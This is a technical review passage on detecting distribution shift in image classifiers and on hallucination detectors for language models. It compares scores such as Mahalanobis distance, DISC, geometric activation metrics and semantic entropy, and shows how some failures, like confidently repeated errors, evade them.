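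Li and colleagues argue that better tuning cannot fix such problems, because the usual detectors measure the wrong thing. Some measure how far an input's features, the network's internal description of it, are from those of the training images. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label applies. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to learn what separates dogs from cats. Mahalanobis distance (the distance from an input's features to the nearest known class, adjusted for the spread of the data) detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54. Uncertainty can also mislead, because a normal photograph that contains several objects can leave the classifier unsure which label applies.

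They also found that the most useful features differ from one foreign set to another. Keeping only the 32 feature directions that best revealed one set of new objects improved detection of that set but worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs. This is a reason to keep several measurements, but adding them up did not reliably help. The sum of a distance score and a confidence score outperformed either score alone for some models on the texture images, but had no clear advantage on the other sets.

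The two kinds of shift are still hard to separate. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies streams of images in which familiar and new objects undergo the same change, such as a change in the weather. The AUROC of some existing detectors fell to around 0.5. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on shifted images of familiar objects and ordinary photographs of new ones. Most had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.69, while the paper's own method, which relies on how the components of an image fit together and less on its appearance, reached about 0.80. That method still produces a single score, so much of the confusion in older detectors may come from what they measure rather than from combining it into one score.

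### One alarm for several kinds of shift

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) shows how well a single score can work when the aim is only detection. The method uses three encoders, pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features. For each encoder, Bhuyan trains models of the features of normal images. A new image then gets a p-value from each encoder, roughly the share of normal images that look at least as unlikely. The final score is the smallest of the three p-values, so it comes from the encoder whose features make the image look most unusual. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of shift, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

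| Encoder | House numbers | New object classes | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| DINOv2 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Smallest p-value of the three | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Each encoder has a weak spot, and the fused score has none of them. However, its AUROC is about 0.02 to 0.03 lower than that of the best encoder for each shift. This loss has the same cause as the loss from covering both directions of a single measurement. To keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, each of three independent tests may flag only about 1.7% of normal images.

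The method depends on at least one encoder's model assigning low likelihoods to the foreign images. When Bhuyan used CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, as the normal data, two of the encoders' models assigned high likelihoods to house numbers. The fused score then scored 0.81 at detecting house numbers, worse than CLIP alone at 0.90.

The monitor could record which encoder produced the smallest p-value. With little extra computation, this might give a clue to the kind of shift, which the p-value alone does not identify. Removing any one encoder lowered the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.13 for the shift in which that encoder specialised and had little effect on the AUROC for the other two shifts.

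### Naming the shift with DISC

Jaziri and colleagues designed DISC to detect a shift and identify its type. They train its diffusion model on normal images and compare each new image before and after the model removes the added noise. Separate measures compare individual pixels, local structure, overall appearance, texture and fine detail. Another measures how stable the network's internal response is to small changes.

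They repeat this at 20 noise levels for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. Heavy noise wipes out fine detail, so the model has to rebuild the broad shapes, while light noise leaves the shapes in place and tests how well the model restores the detail. Six measures at ten levels, for example, would give a vector of 60 numbers.

For CIFAR-10, the foreign inputs were butterflies, handwritten digits, and three altered versions of the normal photographs: mirror images, images with a black patch, and images with small changes calculated to fool a classifier. For ImageNet, they were photographs of familiar objects that classifiers tend to get wrong, photographs of new objects, corrupted photographs, CIFAR-10 images, and handwritten digits. Jaziri and colleagues treat each set as its own type because the best response can differ even between two covariate shifts.

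The researchers tested DISC in three ways. For detection, they fitted a standard outlier detector to the vectors of normal images. For clustering, they used an algorithm to sort the foreign images into groups without labels, then matched the groups to the types. For classification, they trained a small neural network on labelled examples of every type. They ran the same clustering and classification tests on the single scores. They also combined all the existing scores into one list to check whether DISC did better only because it has more numbers.

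| | Detection (AUROC) | Type named correctly by clustering | Type named correctly with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Energy score | 0.82 | 42% | 43% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 49% | 50% |
| Existing scores joined | – | 49% | 71% |
| DISC | 0.83 | 51% | 71% |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| Energy score | 0.51 | 23% | 23% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.64 | 19% | 19% |
| Existing scores joined | – | 23% | 34% |
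| DISC | 0.74 | 48% | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance is the best detector in the table but identifies the type of unfamiliar input correctly only half the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common types. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that a method can tell the types apart.

The CIFAR-10 results are also the best argument for a simpler alternative to DISC. Combining the existing scores raises accuracy at naming the type from 53%, for the best single score, to 71%, and DISC adds less than one percentage point. Together, the existing scores already contained nearly all the information that DISC used. Without labels, though, neither approach does much better than Mahalanobis distance. A team that already runs several detectors could therefore start by keeping their scores separate and labelling some past failures.

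On ImageNet, DISC has a large advantage with and without labels. Most of it seems to come from the variety of measures rather than the number of noise levels. With labels and every noise level, pixel differences alone gave 39% accuracy and local structure alone gave 50%. All the measures together gave 57% at the single best noise level and 61% with every level in the same experiment.

The set-up may partly explain the size of the advantage. Jaziri and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs to 64 × 64 pixels, but the classifier behind the existing scores normally takes 224 × 224 images. Several of those scores detected foreign images no better than chance, so combining them was unlikely to reveal much. The CIFAR-10 photographs and the digits also had to be enlarged to 64 × 64, which may leave traces that make them easy to recognise. DISC's texture measure alone detected them with AUROCs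 of 0.96 and 0.99.

The 62% accuracy at naming test sets also counts all errors equally, though some may matter more to an operator than others. Mistaking a corrupted photograph for a difficult one may do no harm if both call for a more robust model, but mistaking a new object for either could lead someone to clean an image that the model has no correct label for.

A monitor also has to detect an unfamiliar input before it can usefully label its type. On the three ImageNet types made up of natural photographs, DISC's detection AUROC was only 0.56 for corrupted images, 0.61 for difficult images and 0.66 for new objects. At a 5% false alarm rate, a monitor with these scores would probably miss most of these images. Detection was better on tabular data, with an average AUROC of 0.86, but using a second measure added only 0.01 to the AUROC of reconstruction error alone.

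Both naming tests also relied on knowing the types in advance. Jaziri and colleagues gave the clustering algorithm the number of types and trained the neural network on examples of each, so neither test shows what would happen with a type that nobody had anticipated. DISC is slower than the existing scores because it runs the denoising model at many noise levels and then computes every measure, while most existing scores need only a single pass through a classifier. Jaziri and colleagues compare the computation it requires to that of running several models and combining their answers. An operator could avoid most of that computation by running DISC only on inputs that a faster detector has flagged, but any inputs that detector missed would then never reach DISC.

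## Hallucination detectors that read different failures in opposite directions

Image experiments usually compare sets of pictures that differ in many ways at once. With text, a researcher can add one fault at a time to a correct answer, which makes it easier to see what changes a score. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) did this in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* for hallucinations, the fluent but false or unsupported statements that language models sometimes produce. They tested three scores computed from a model's internal activity and found that two of them rise with some faults and fall sharply with another.

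### Three scores from inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers. For a text of m tokens, the dot products of all pairs of vectors form an m × m table called the Gram matrix. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ describe how the vectors are spread out. One eigenvalue is large and the rest are close to zero if the vectors all point nearly the same way, while the eigenvalues are more equal if the vectors point in many different directions.

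The hidden score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues, (1/m) Σ log λᵢ. It measures the volume that the vectors span, and a few eigenvalues near zero can lower it greatly.

Matrix entropy is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the eigenvalue λᵢ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. It is low when one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest and highest when all are equal. Eigenvalues near zero hardly affect it.

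The attention score comes from a different part of the model, the attention heads. When a layer updates a token's vector, each head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one. The score is the logarithm of the weight a head gives to the token being updated, averaged over all tokens and heads.

Earlier experiments linked hallucinations to high hidden scores and high attention scores, so a detector based on them flags high values. However, *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses closely related scores and treats low values as the warning sign.

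### One correct answer, damaged in five ways

Yeats and colleagues started from 550 questions with numerical answers. The questions asked for products of two numbers, years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. Each correct response repeats the question and gives the number, for example that the answer to "What is 46 × 53?" is 2438. The researchers then damaged the responses in five ways, each at three levels of severity:

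- Incorrect: they changed the number, in multiplication by at most 9 at the mildest level and by 100 to 999 at the most severe.
- Hedged: they put "probably", "maybe" or "not" before the number.
- Irrelevant: they left the response alone but replaced the question before it, at the most severe level with one from another subject.
- Incoherent: they repeated the response two to four times with wrong and inconsistent numbers, and gave the correct number only in the last repetition.
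- Incomplete: they cut the response off after 90%, 80% or 70% of its length.

The model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, read these texts but did not write them. The table gives the AUROC for each score on a pool of 225 questions from all three subjects. Every row except the first is for the most severe damage.

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, small error | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
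| Incorrect, large error | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedged | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevant | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherent | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incomplete | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The hidden score detects irrelevant answers well. Its AUROC of 0.03 for incoherent answers is an even stronger signal, but in the wrong direction. A detector that flagged low scores instead would have an AUROC of 0.97 for incoherent answers.

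A detector that flags scores above a fixed threshold would miss almost all of the incoherent answers. Suppose it flags 5% of correct answers. Any incoherent answer it flags then outscores the other 95% of correct answers. If it flags a share p of the incoherent answers, the AUROC is at least 0.95p, so with an AUROC of 0.03, p is at most about 3%. Flagging low scores instead would catch the incoherent answers but at most about 6% of the irrelevant ones. A two-sided threshold, like the one for early exits and loops, could catch both kinds of failure but would not show which had occurred.

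On the multiplication questions, the hidden score and matrix entropy give nearly opposite results. The hidden score has an AUROC of 0.00 for incoherent answers and 0.99 for incomplete ones, while matrix entropy has 0.99 for incoherent answers and 0.00 for incomplete ones. A monitor that kept both scores could therefore tell the two faults apart by which score was high. Pairing the hidden score with the attention score would help much less, because those two respond to each fault in nearly the same way.

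An invented example suggests why the two scores disagree. Suppose a complete answer has two tokens whose vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Cutting the answer off leaves one token. Repeating the complete answer instead adds a near-copy of each token, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original.

| Answer | Eigenvalues | Hidden score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
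| Complete | 1.5, 0.5 | −0.14 | 0.56 |
| Repeated | 2.85, 0.95, 0.15, 0.05 | −0.97 | 0.76 |

The near-copies add two small eigenvalues. Their logarithms are strongly negative, which lowers the hidden score, but the eigenvalues still add a little to the entropy. Cutting the answer off raises the hidden score and lowers the entropy. Yeats and colleagues found the same directions, and the example produces them without using the meaning of the tokens.

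The scores may therefore reflect repetition and length more than incoherence. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with its own detector, which counts how many directions in the hidden vectors are nearly as strong as the strongest one. The count cannot exceed the number of tokens, so longer texts can reach higher values. A useful control for the incoherence result would be a response that gives the correct number four times. If its hidden score fell just as far, the score would be detecting repetition.

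In the hedging row, the word inserted at the most severe level is "not", which turns a true statement into a false one. The scores in that row therefore reflect denial and provide little evidence of how the detectors respond to ordinary doubt.

Each figure in the table comes from whichever of the model's 32 layers gave the highest AUROC. Choosing the layer after seeing the results inflates a figure such as 0.94, and someone who had to choose in advance would probably get a lower one. It also makes the 0.03 more convincing, because no layer scored higher. The 0.94 came from the first layer, where incoherent answers also scored below correct ones in at least 97% of pairs, so the opposite signatures occur within a single layer.

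It is less clear how much of this carries over to errors that models make on their own. The answers follow one template, and Yeats and colleagues tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters. Raimondi and colleagues tested the hidden score on model-written texts in which people had marked the errors. With Llama-3-8B, its AUROC was 0.57 on FAVA, a collection of factual errors, and 0.55 on summaries from RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. Their own score reached 0.67 on FAVA and 0.62 on the RAGTruth summaries.

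These results do not rule out opposite signatures in natural text. FAVA distinguishes six types of error, including wrong names, invented statements and contradictions, but Raimondi and colleagues merged them into one yes-or-no label. An AUROC of 0.57 could mean that the hidden score barely changes for any of the six types, or that it rises sharply for some and falls sharply for others, so the effects cancel. Separate figures for each type would show which explanation is right.

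### When the baseline is the problem

Within a single subject, some of the three scores detect a slightly wrong number much better than guessing, though none does in the first row of the table, which pools the subjects. For small errors, the hidden score has an AUROC of 0.88 in multiplication, 0.66 in history and 0.51 in counting. Pooling hides this signal because the subject of a question affects the score more than the correctness of the answer does.

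Yeats and colleagues remove this effect by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. They make six copies by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5 to the number in the response, and compute the score f for each. They then subtract the copies' average score μ from the original's score and divide by the copies' standard deviation σ, which gives (f − μ)/σ. A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies, while a wrong answer should not stand out in this way.

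Suppose a correct multiplication has a hidden score of 5.0 and its altered copies average 5.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A correct count has a hidden score of 8.0, and its copies average 8.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The raw scores of the two correct answers differ by 3.0, far more than the 0.3 that separates right from wrong in multiplication. Subtracting the copies' average from each score and dividing by their standard deviation gives both correct answers a score of −3, so one threshold can work for both subjects.

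For small errors in the pooled questions, this adjustment raised the AUROC from about 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score. The hidden score had seemed uninformative about small errors because its baseline was bad. This is good evidence for the defenders of single scores, since the adjusted hidden score is still one number and needed neither a second type of score nor a label for the fault.

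The method takes more compute than the raw score because the model must process seven versions of every answer. A person or another model must also find the exact words to check and choose sensible alternatives, which is easy for a year or a product but harder for a legal argument. Yeats and colleagues report the adjusted scores only for incorrect numbers, so their results don't show whether the same adjustment would stop the score from moving in opposite directions for irrelevant and incoherent answers.

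### Sorting answers by their position

Many companies use language models through an interface that does not expose the model's internal activity. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) asks what a monitor can detect from the text alone. The method uses a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a whole text into a vector. The encoder is trained to give related texts similar vectors, so texts with similar topics and wording get vectors that point in similar directions.

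Marín distinguishes three types of failure by where the answer's vector lies:

- Unfaithfulness to a source: the system supplies a document, but the answer stays closer to the question than to the document.
- Content outside the plausible region: the answer lies away from the area where answers with a suitable topic, vocabulary and sentence pattern would be. Invented institutions and mechanisms are examples.
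- Factual error within the right frame: the answer lies inside that area but is wrong, like "Sydney" as the capital of Australia.

For the first type, Marín uses the Semantic Grounding Index, which is the angle between the answer and the question divided by the angle between the answer and the source document. An answer 60° from the question and 40° from the source has an index of 1.5. With the angles swapped, the index is about 0.67. Values below 1 suggest that the answer repeats the question's content without using the source.

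Marín tested the index on HaluEval, a collection of questions with correct answers and false answers that ChatGPT wrote on request. Across 10,000 examples and five encoders, the index averaged 1.18 for correct answers and 0.91 for false ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.81. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another scored lower, at 0.75, but plain cosine similarity scored higher, at 0.94. Marín argues that the index's advantage is diagnostic, because a low value indicates that the answer did not draw on the source.

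*Semantic Grounding Index* (Marin, 2025), an earlier paper, casts some doubt on that diagnosis. It examined the two angles separately. The angle to the question differed between correct and false answers by about 1.4 to 1.6 standard deviations, while the angle to the source differed by only about 0.4, so a low index is mostly evidence that an answer resembles the question.

Another result in the later paper is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In 500 pairs from HaluEval, the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the encoder. If false answers stay close to the question, the false answer should have been the closer one in most pairs. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is unclear which direction should count as suspicious, even within HaluEval.

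HaluEval is also an easy test. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.98 on it by comparing only the wording of the false and reference answers. Most of the 22 detectors they examined did little better than guessing on answers that models generated freely, although two trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91 on one set of these answers. The grounding index was not among the 22, but its HaluEval result may depend on the same differences in wording.

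To get more natural mistakes, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and compared the made-up answers with correct ones. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The result depended strongly on the kind of error. Some errors brought in vocabulary from a neighbouring field, as when a false account of the gene-editing tool CRISPR described protein folding. Others kept the usual pattern of a technical explanation, as when a false account of a database command changed only what the command does. The correct answer was closer in 88% of pairs in subjects where errors were mostly of the first kind and in 57% where they were mostly of the second. All the made-up answers came from one person, which limits how far these percentages generalise.

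For the third type, factual error within the right frame, Marín predicts that the angles between question and answer can't be used to detect the error. The encoder's training rewards shared topic and wording, not truth, so "Sydney" and "Canberra" should have similar embeddings. Marín tested this on TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions, using a second index. This index measures whether the step from question to answer points in the same direction as it does for known good answers. Its AUROC was 0.54, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, which is consistent with the prediction.

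Other measures on the same questions differed from chance. Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.37 and the text-inference model 0.31, so both tended to rank the misconception above the true answer. Reversing their scores would give 0.63 and 0.69. A classifier trained on the encoder's vectors reached 0.73. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more cautious than the false ones. If so, the classifier would fail on a misconception written in cautious language. The explanation is plausible, but a convincing test would need true and false answers in the same style.

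### A prediction of opposite signatures that failed

Korun (2026) also sorts hallucinations by position, but inside the language model. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* found that token vectors form clusters in all 11 models examined, and it uses these clusters to define three types of hallucination. In drift, a vague prompt gives the model little guidance and the text slides into generic words. In wrong-region errors, the model picks the wrong meaning of an ambiguous prompt. In coverage gaps, the prompt combines ideas that the model did not encounter in training.

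Drift should produce vectors that belong only weakly to any cluster, whereas wrong-region errors should produce vectors that belong strongly to one.

Clusters can exist without errors falling where the taxonomy places them. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tested where errors fall in GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, using 15 prompts for each type. The drift prompts were fragments such as "It is", the ambiguous prompts included "She picked up the bat and", and the coverage-gap prompts used phrases such as "xenoplasmic refractometry". Korun generated text from every prompt in 20 separate runs and measured how long the token vectors were and how close they were to the clusters.

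No measure distinguished drift from wrong-region errors in more than three of the 20 runs. Korun also set thresholds that assigned each token to one of the three types or to none. Of the tokens assigned a type, only about 35% were assigned the intended one, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

Only coverage gaps had a consistent signature, and its direction depended on where Korun measured it. Tokens from these prompts had the longest fixed vocabulary vectors in all 20 runs. After correction for multiple comparisons, they differed significantly from wrong-region tokens in 14 runs and from drift tokens in 11. The vectors that the last layer computes for them as the model writes were the shortest in 19 runs, but the difference was rarely significant. A monitor that combined the two measurements could cancel out its only useful signal.

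The coverage-gap result may have a simpler explanation. The prompts contain rare or invented words, and the model may continue them with other rare words, which have longer vocabulary vectors. Korun also did not check whether the generated texts were hallucinations of the intended types. The experiment therefore shows that certain prompts leave a trace, but not that a type of error does.

Other studies could easily report signatures that do not exist if they count each token as an independent observation. Each token depends on those before it, so a text of 60 tokens is not 60 independent observations. When Korun treated tokens as independent, significant differences appeared 4 to 16 times as often as when each prompt counted once.

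Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, repeated the test with 30 prompts per type, after rescaling the vectors so that every direction varied equally. Wrong-region errors differed from coverage gaps in 8 of 20 runs, but from drift in only 3. Another measure had seemed to separate drift from coverage gaps in 13 of 20 runs with the original 15 prompts, but did so in only 1 run with 30. Korun suggests that drift and wrong-region errors may separate in larger models, but the opposite signatures that the taxonomy predicts for them are still a hypothesis.

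### Opposite signatures and absent ones

A failure mode has an absent signature in a measurement if the measurement has the same distribution in failures as in normal cases. The measurement's AUROC for that failure is then 0.5 in both directions, and neither reversing the score nor using a two-sided threshold can help. The monitor needs new evidence to detect the failure. When failures have opposite signatures, the measurement already contains useful information, which a monitor can recover by tracking whether the score is unusually high or low, or by adding a score that reacts differently.

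An AUROC near 0.5 is not enough to identify a monitor's problem. Pooling the failures can make opposite signatures cancel, and a changing baseline can hide a real signal, as it did for small numerical errors. A score may also miss a signature that is present in the activity it summarises. A stronger test is to train a separate classifier on the full vectors for each type of failure.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on short factual statements in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago. The same link gives the correct answer when the question is where he studied. If the person is obscure, the model may have learned almost nothing about them and produce a city with little connection to the name.

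To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated with the name if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. They then trained classifiers on the internal activity of LLaMA-3-8B to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated ones. The probability the model gave its answer was no better than guessing at distinguishing associated errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.49.

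Associated errors therefore leave only a weak signal, though an AUROC of 0.69 is better than chance. Comparing the answer with altered copies might not strengthen the signal much, because that method relies on the correct answer standing out from its neighbours. If the model has a stronger link to Chicago than to Honolulu, the wrong city may stand out instead.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the model to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that had produced such errors. It declined 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had produced them only to 33%.

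They recommend connecting models to fact-checkers or systems that look up sources. A monitor that checks Obama's birthplace against a reliable biography can work even if the model's internal activity is the same for a true memory and a false one.

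## Confident errors and uncertain errors

A language model that has learned almost nothing about a person may name a different birthplace each time someone asks. That variation suggests the model is guessing, and a monitor can measure it without a reference source or access to the model's internal activity. Many hallucination detectors therefore use the model's uncertainty as their suspicion score. This score could miss errors caused by a strong but misleading association. For example, a model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago may wrongly name it as his birthplace every time.

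### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The self-consistency method uses this variation by asking the question several times, keeping the most common answer, and treating the share of answers that match it as a measure of confidence.

Agreement is harder to count when the answers are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped answers by meaning. Their method draws ten answers, and a separate language model judges whether any two imply each other. If they do, they go in the same group. In the simplest version, if a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0 when all ten answers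 mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups.

Suppose four models each answer "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times.

| Model | Ten answers | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra 10 | 100% | 0 |
| B | Canberra 9, Sydney 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| C | Sydney 10 | 100% | 0 |
| D | Sydney 4, Melbourne 2, Perth 2, Brisbane 1, Canberra 1 | 40% | 1.47 |

Semantic entropy identifies model D as unreliable, but it gives model C, which is always wrong, the same score as model A, which is always right, and a lower score than model B. The two-sided threshold worked for step counts because normal counts lie between the two kinds of failure. It can't help here, since 0 is the lowest possible entropy and is also common for correct answers. A monitor that flagged an entropy of 0 would flag model A as well.

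Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on the exact wording. The models date from 2023, but researchers still use the method as a standard comparison. Farquhar and colleagues say semantic entropy does not suit consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. On the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

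In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much semantic entropy misses. They drew 15 further samples for each wrong answer and counted the error as repeated if all 15 meant the same as the original. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones. The definition of a repeated error almost guarantees the low AUROC, because when all the samples agree, their entropy is near 0 and can at best tie with that of a correct answer.

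Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal activity, which is a better test because it does not count agreement. Its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.96 for varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 for repeated ones. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect even with other evidence, but the classifier still detects them better than chance.

### How the mix of errors changes the score

A single AUROC for all errors can hide this difference and even reverse a comparison between models. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) asked four models factual questions three times each. It counted a question as an error if none of the three answers was right, and as a repeated error if at least two of the wrong answers matched. For example, one model answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. The table compares two of the models on one question set, PopQA,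 with disagreement among the answers as the suspicion score.

| | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that repeat | 65% | 16% |
| AUROC for repeated errors | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| AUROC for varying errors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| AUROC for all errors | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The detector does worse on Dream for both kinds of error, but its overall result there is better. The last row averages the two rows above it, weighted by how common each kind is, and most of Dream's errors are of the kind that is easier to detect. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the detector works better on Dream.

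Agreement between samples determines both an error's group and its score, so part of the AUROC gap between confident and uncertain errors is built in. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups fixed and tried other scores. Scores based on how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning still showed a gap of 0.08 to 0.29, though these scores also depend on variation between samples.

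The researchers' strictest test used one response at a time. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps, so they could train a detector on when each answer token became fixed and how confident the model was. On LLaDA, the gap shrank to 0.09–0.12 but remained statistically significant on all three sets of questions. On Dream, it was significant on only one. The detector's AUROC for repeated errors was 0.60 to 0.79.

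Whether an error repeats also depends on the model. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error but Dream's errors varied. The reverse happened on 17, and both models repeated an error on only 67.

This suggests using a second model as a check. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Adding a classifier that reads a second model's internal activity improved detection of repeated errors in all their tests. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation, which measures how improbable an answer is under a second model in a single pass. Neither check would help much with a misconception that both models had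 learned.

Repeated errors may matter more as models improve. Tan and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. All nine are well behind today's best models, but if the pattern continues, self-consistency will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Defenders of a single score can look for one that rises for both kinds of error. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) proposes such a score. The method treats the model's own answer as correct and computes the gradient g, which describes how a small change to the model's parameters would affect the probability of that answer. It then adds random noise to the input and computes the gradient again. The score is ‖g‖ × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two gradients.

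The idea is that many overlapping patterns support a well-learned fact, so a little noise should barely change the gradient's direction, whereas a memorised error has less support. An answer the model is unsure of should also have an unstable gradient. Liew and colleagues report that the score outperforms entropy-based detectors. Their theory is less convincing than this result because it assumes that g is zero before the noise is added, which would make the score zero too. If the score also works on other models, that will weaken the case for using typed alerts to detect confident errors. The score will still not distinguish confident errors from guesses.

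### Two meanings of confabulation

Researchers use the word "confabulation" for different kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one.

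*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for errors that no tested rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects. The sotorasib error would not qualify, because asking again can give the right answer. Kim and colleagues call that kind of error a semantic illusion. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Both meanings are still in use, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for example, uses the older one.

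The terms "recoverable error" and "persistent error" avoid the confusion. A confident wrong answer is recoverable if at least one tested rewording or setting produces the right answer, and persistent if none does. An error can be persistent without being repeated, as when a model gives a different wrong date every time, whatever the wording. A repeated error can also be recoverable. For example, a model may answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for Australia's capital, but "Canberra" when asked where the country's parliament sits.

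### The rewording test

Kim and colleagues begin with short factual questions that a model has answered wrongly. They ask each question again in 30 paraphrases, with three instructions that request only a brief answer and five sampling settings, which makes 450 combinations. They then label the question as follows:

- Recoverable error: at least one combination gives the right answer.
- Admitted uncertainty: no combination gives the right answer, but the model expresses doubt in at least one.
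- Persistent error: every answer is wrong, and none expresses doubt.

They also label the questions a second time with a fourth instruction, which invites the model to say "I don't know" if it is unsure. This changes the labels a great deal, as the shares with ten paraphrases show.

| Share of wrong answers | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 62% | 64% |
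| Persistent | 36% | 4% |
| Admitted uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Most of the persistent errors were therefore on questions where the model would admit doubt if invited to. An operator could easily add such an invitation, but these shares do not measure how many correct answers it would turn into refusals.

The labels depend on which paraphrases the researchers try. Another paraphrase can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit. Llama 3.1 8B answered the median recoverable question correctly in only 13% of its paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 13% chance of success, 10 paraphrases would all fail 25% of the time, and 30 would all fail 1.5% of the time. In practice, Kim and colleagues found that labels based on 10 paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30, and recommend using about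 10.

More attempts also give the model more chances to guess correctly. A model that chose at random among seven plausible composers would be right 14% of the time, close to the median for recoverable questions. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely on average. This is evidence against hidden hints, but it does not rule out lucky guesses, so the model may not know the answer at all for some recoverable errors.

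### What uncertainty detectors catch

Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Some detect errors, some correct them, and some do both. The methods received only the original question, not the rewordings or the labels. Seven use some form of uncertainty to detect errors. The table gives their averages, each followed by the standard deviation between methods.

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Admitted uncertainty |
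|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the invitation** | | | |
| Mean suspicion score | 0.54 ± 0.21 | 0.43 ± 0.20 | 0.61 ± 0.25 |
| Miss rate | 34% ± 26 | 36% ± 25 | 23% ± 21 |
| **With the invitation** | | | |
| Mean suspicion score | 0.42 ± 0.29 | 0.42 ± 0.21 | 0.57 ± 0.19 |
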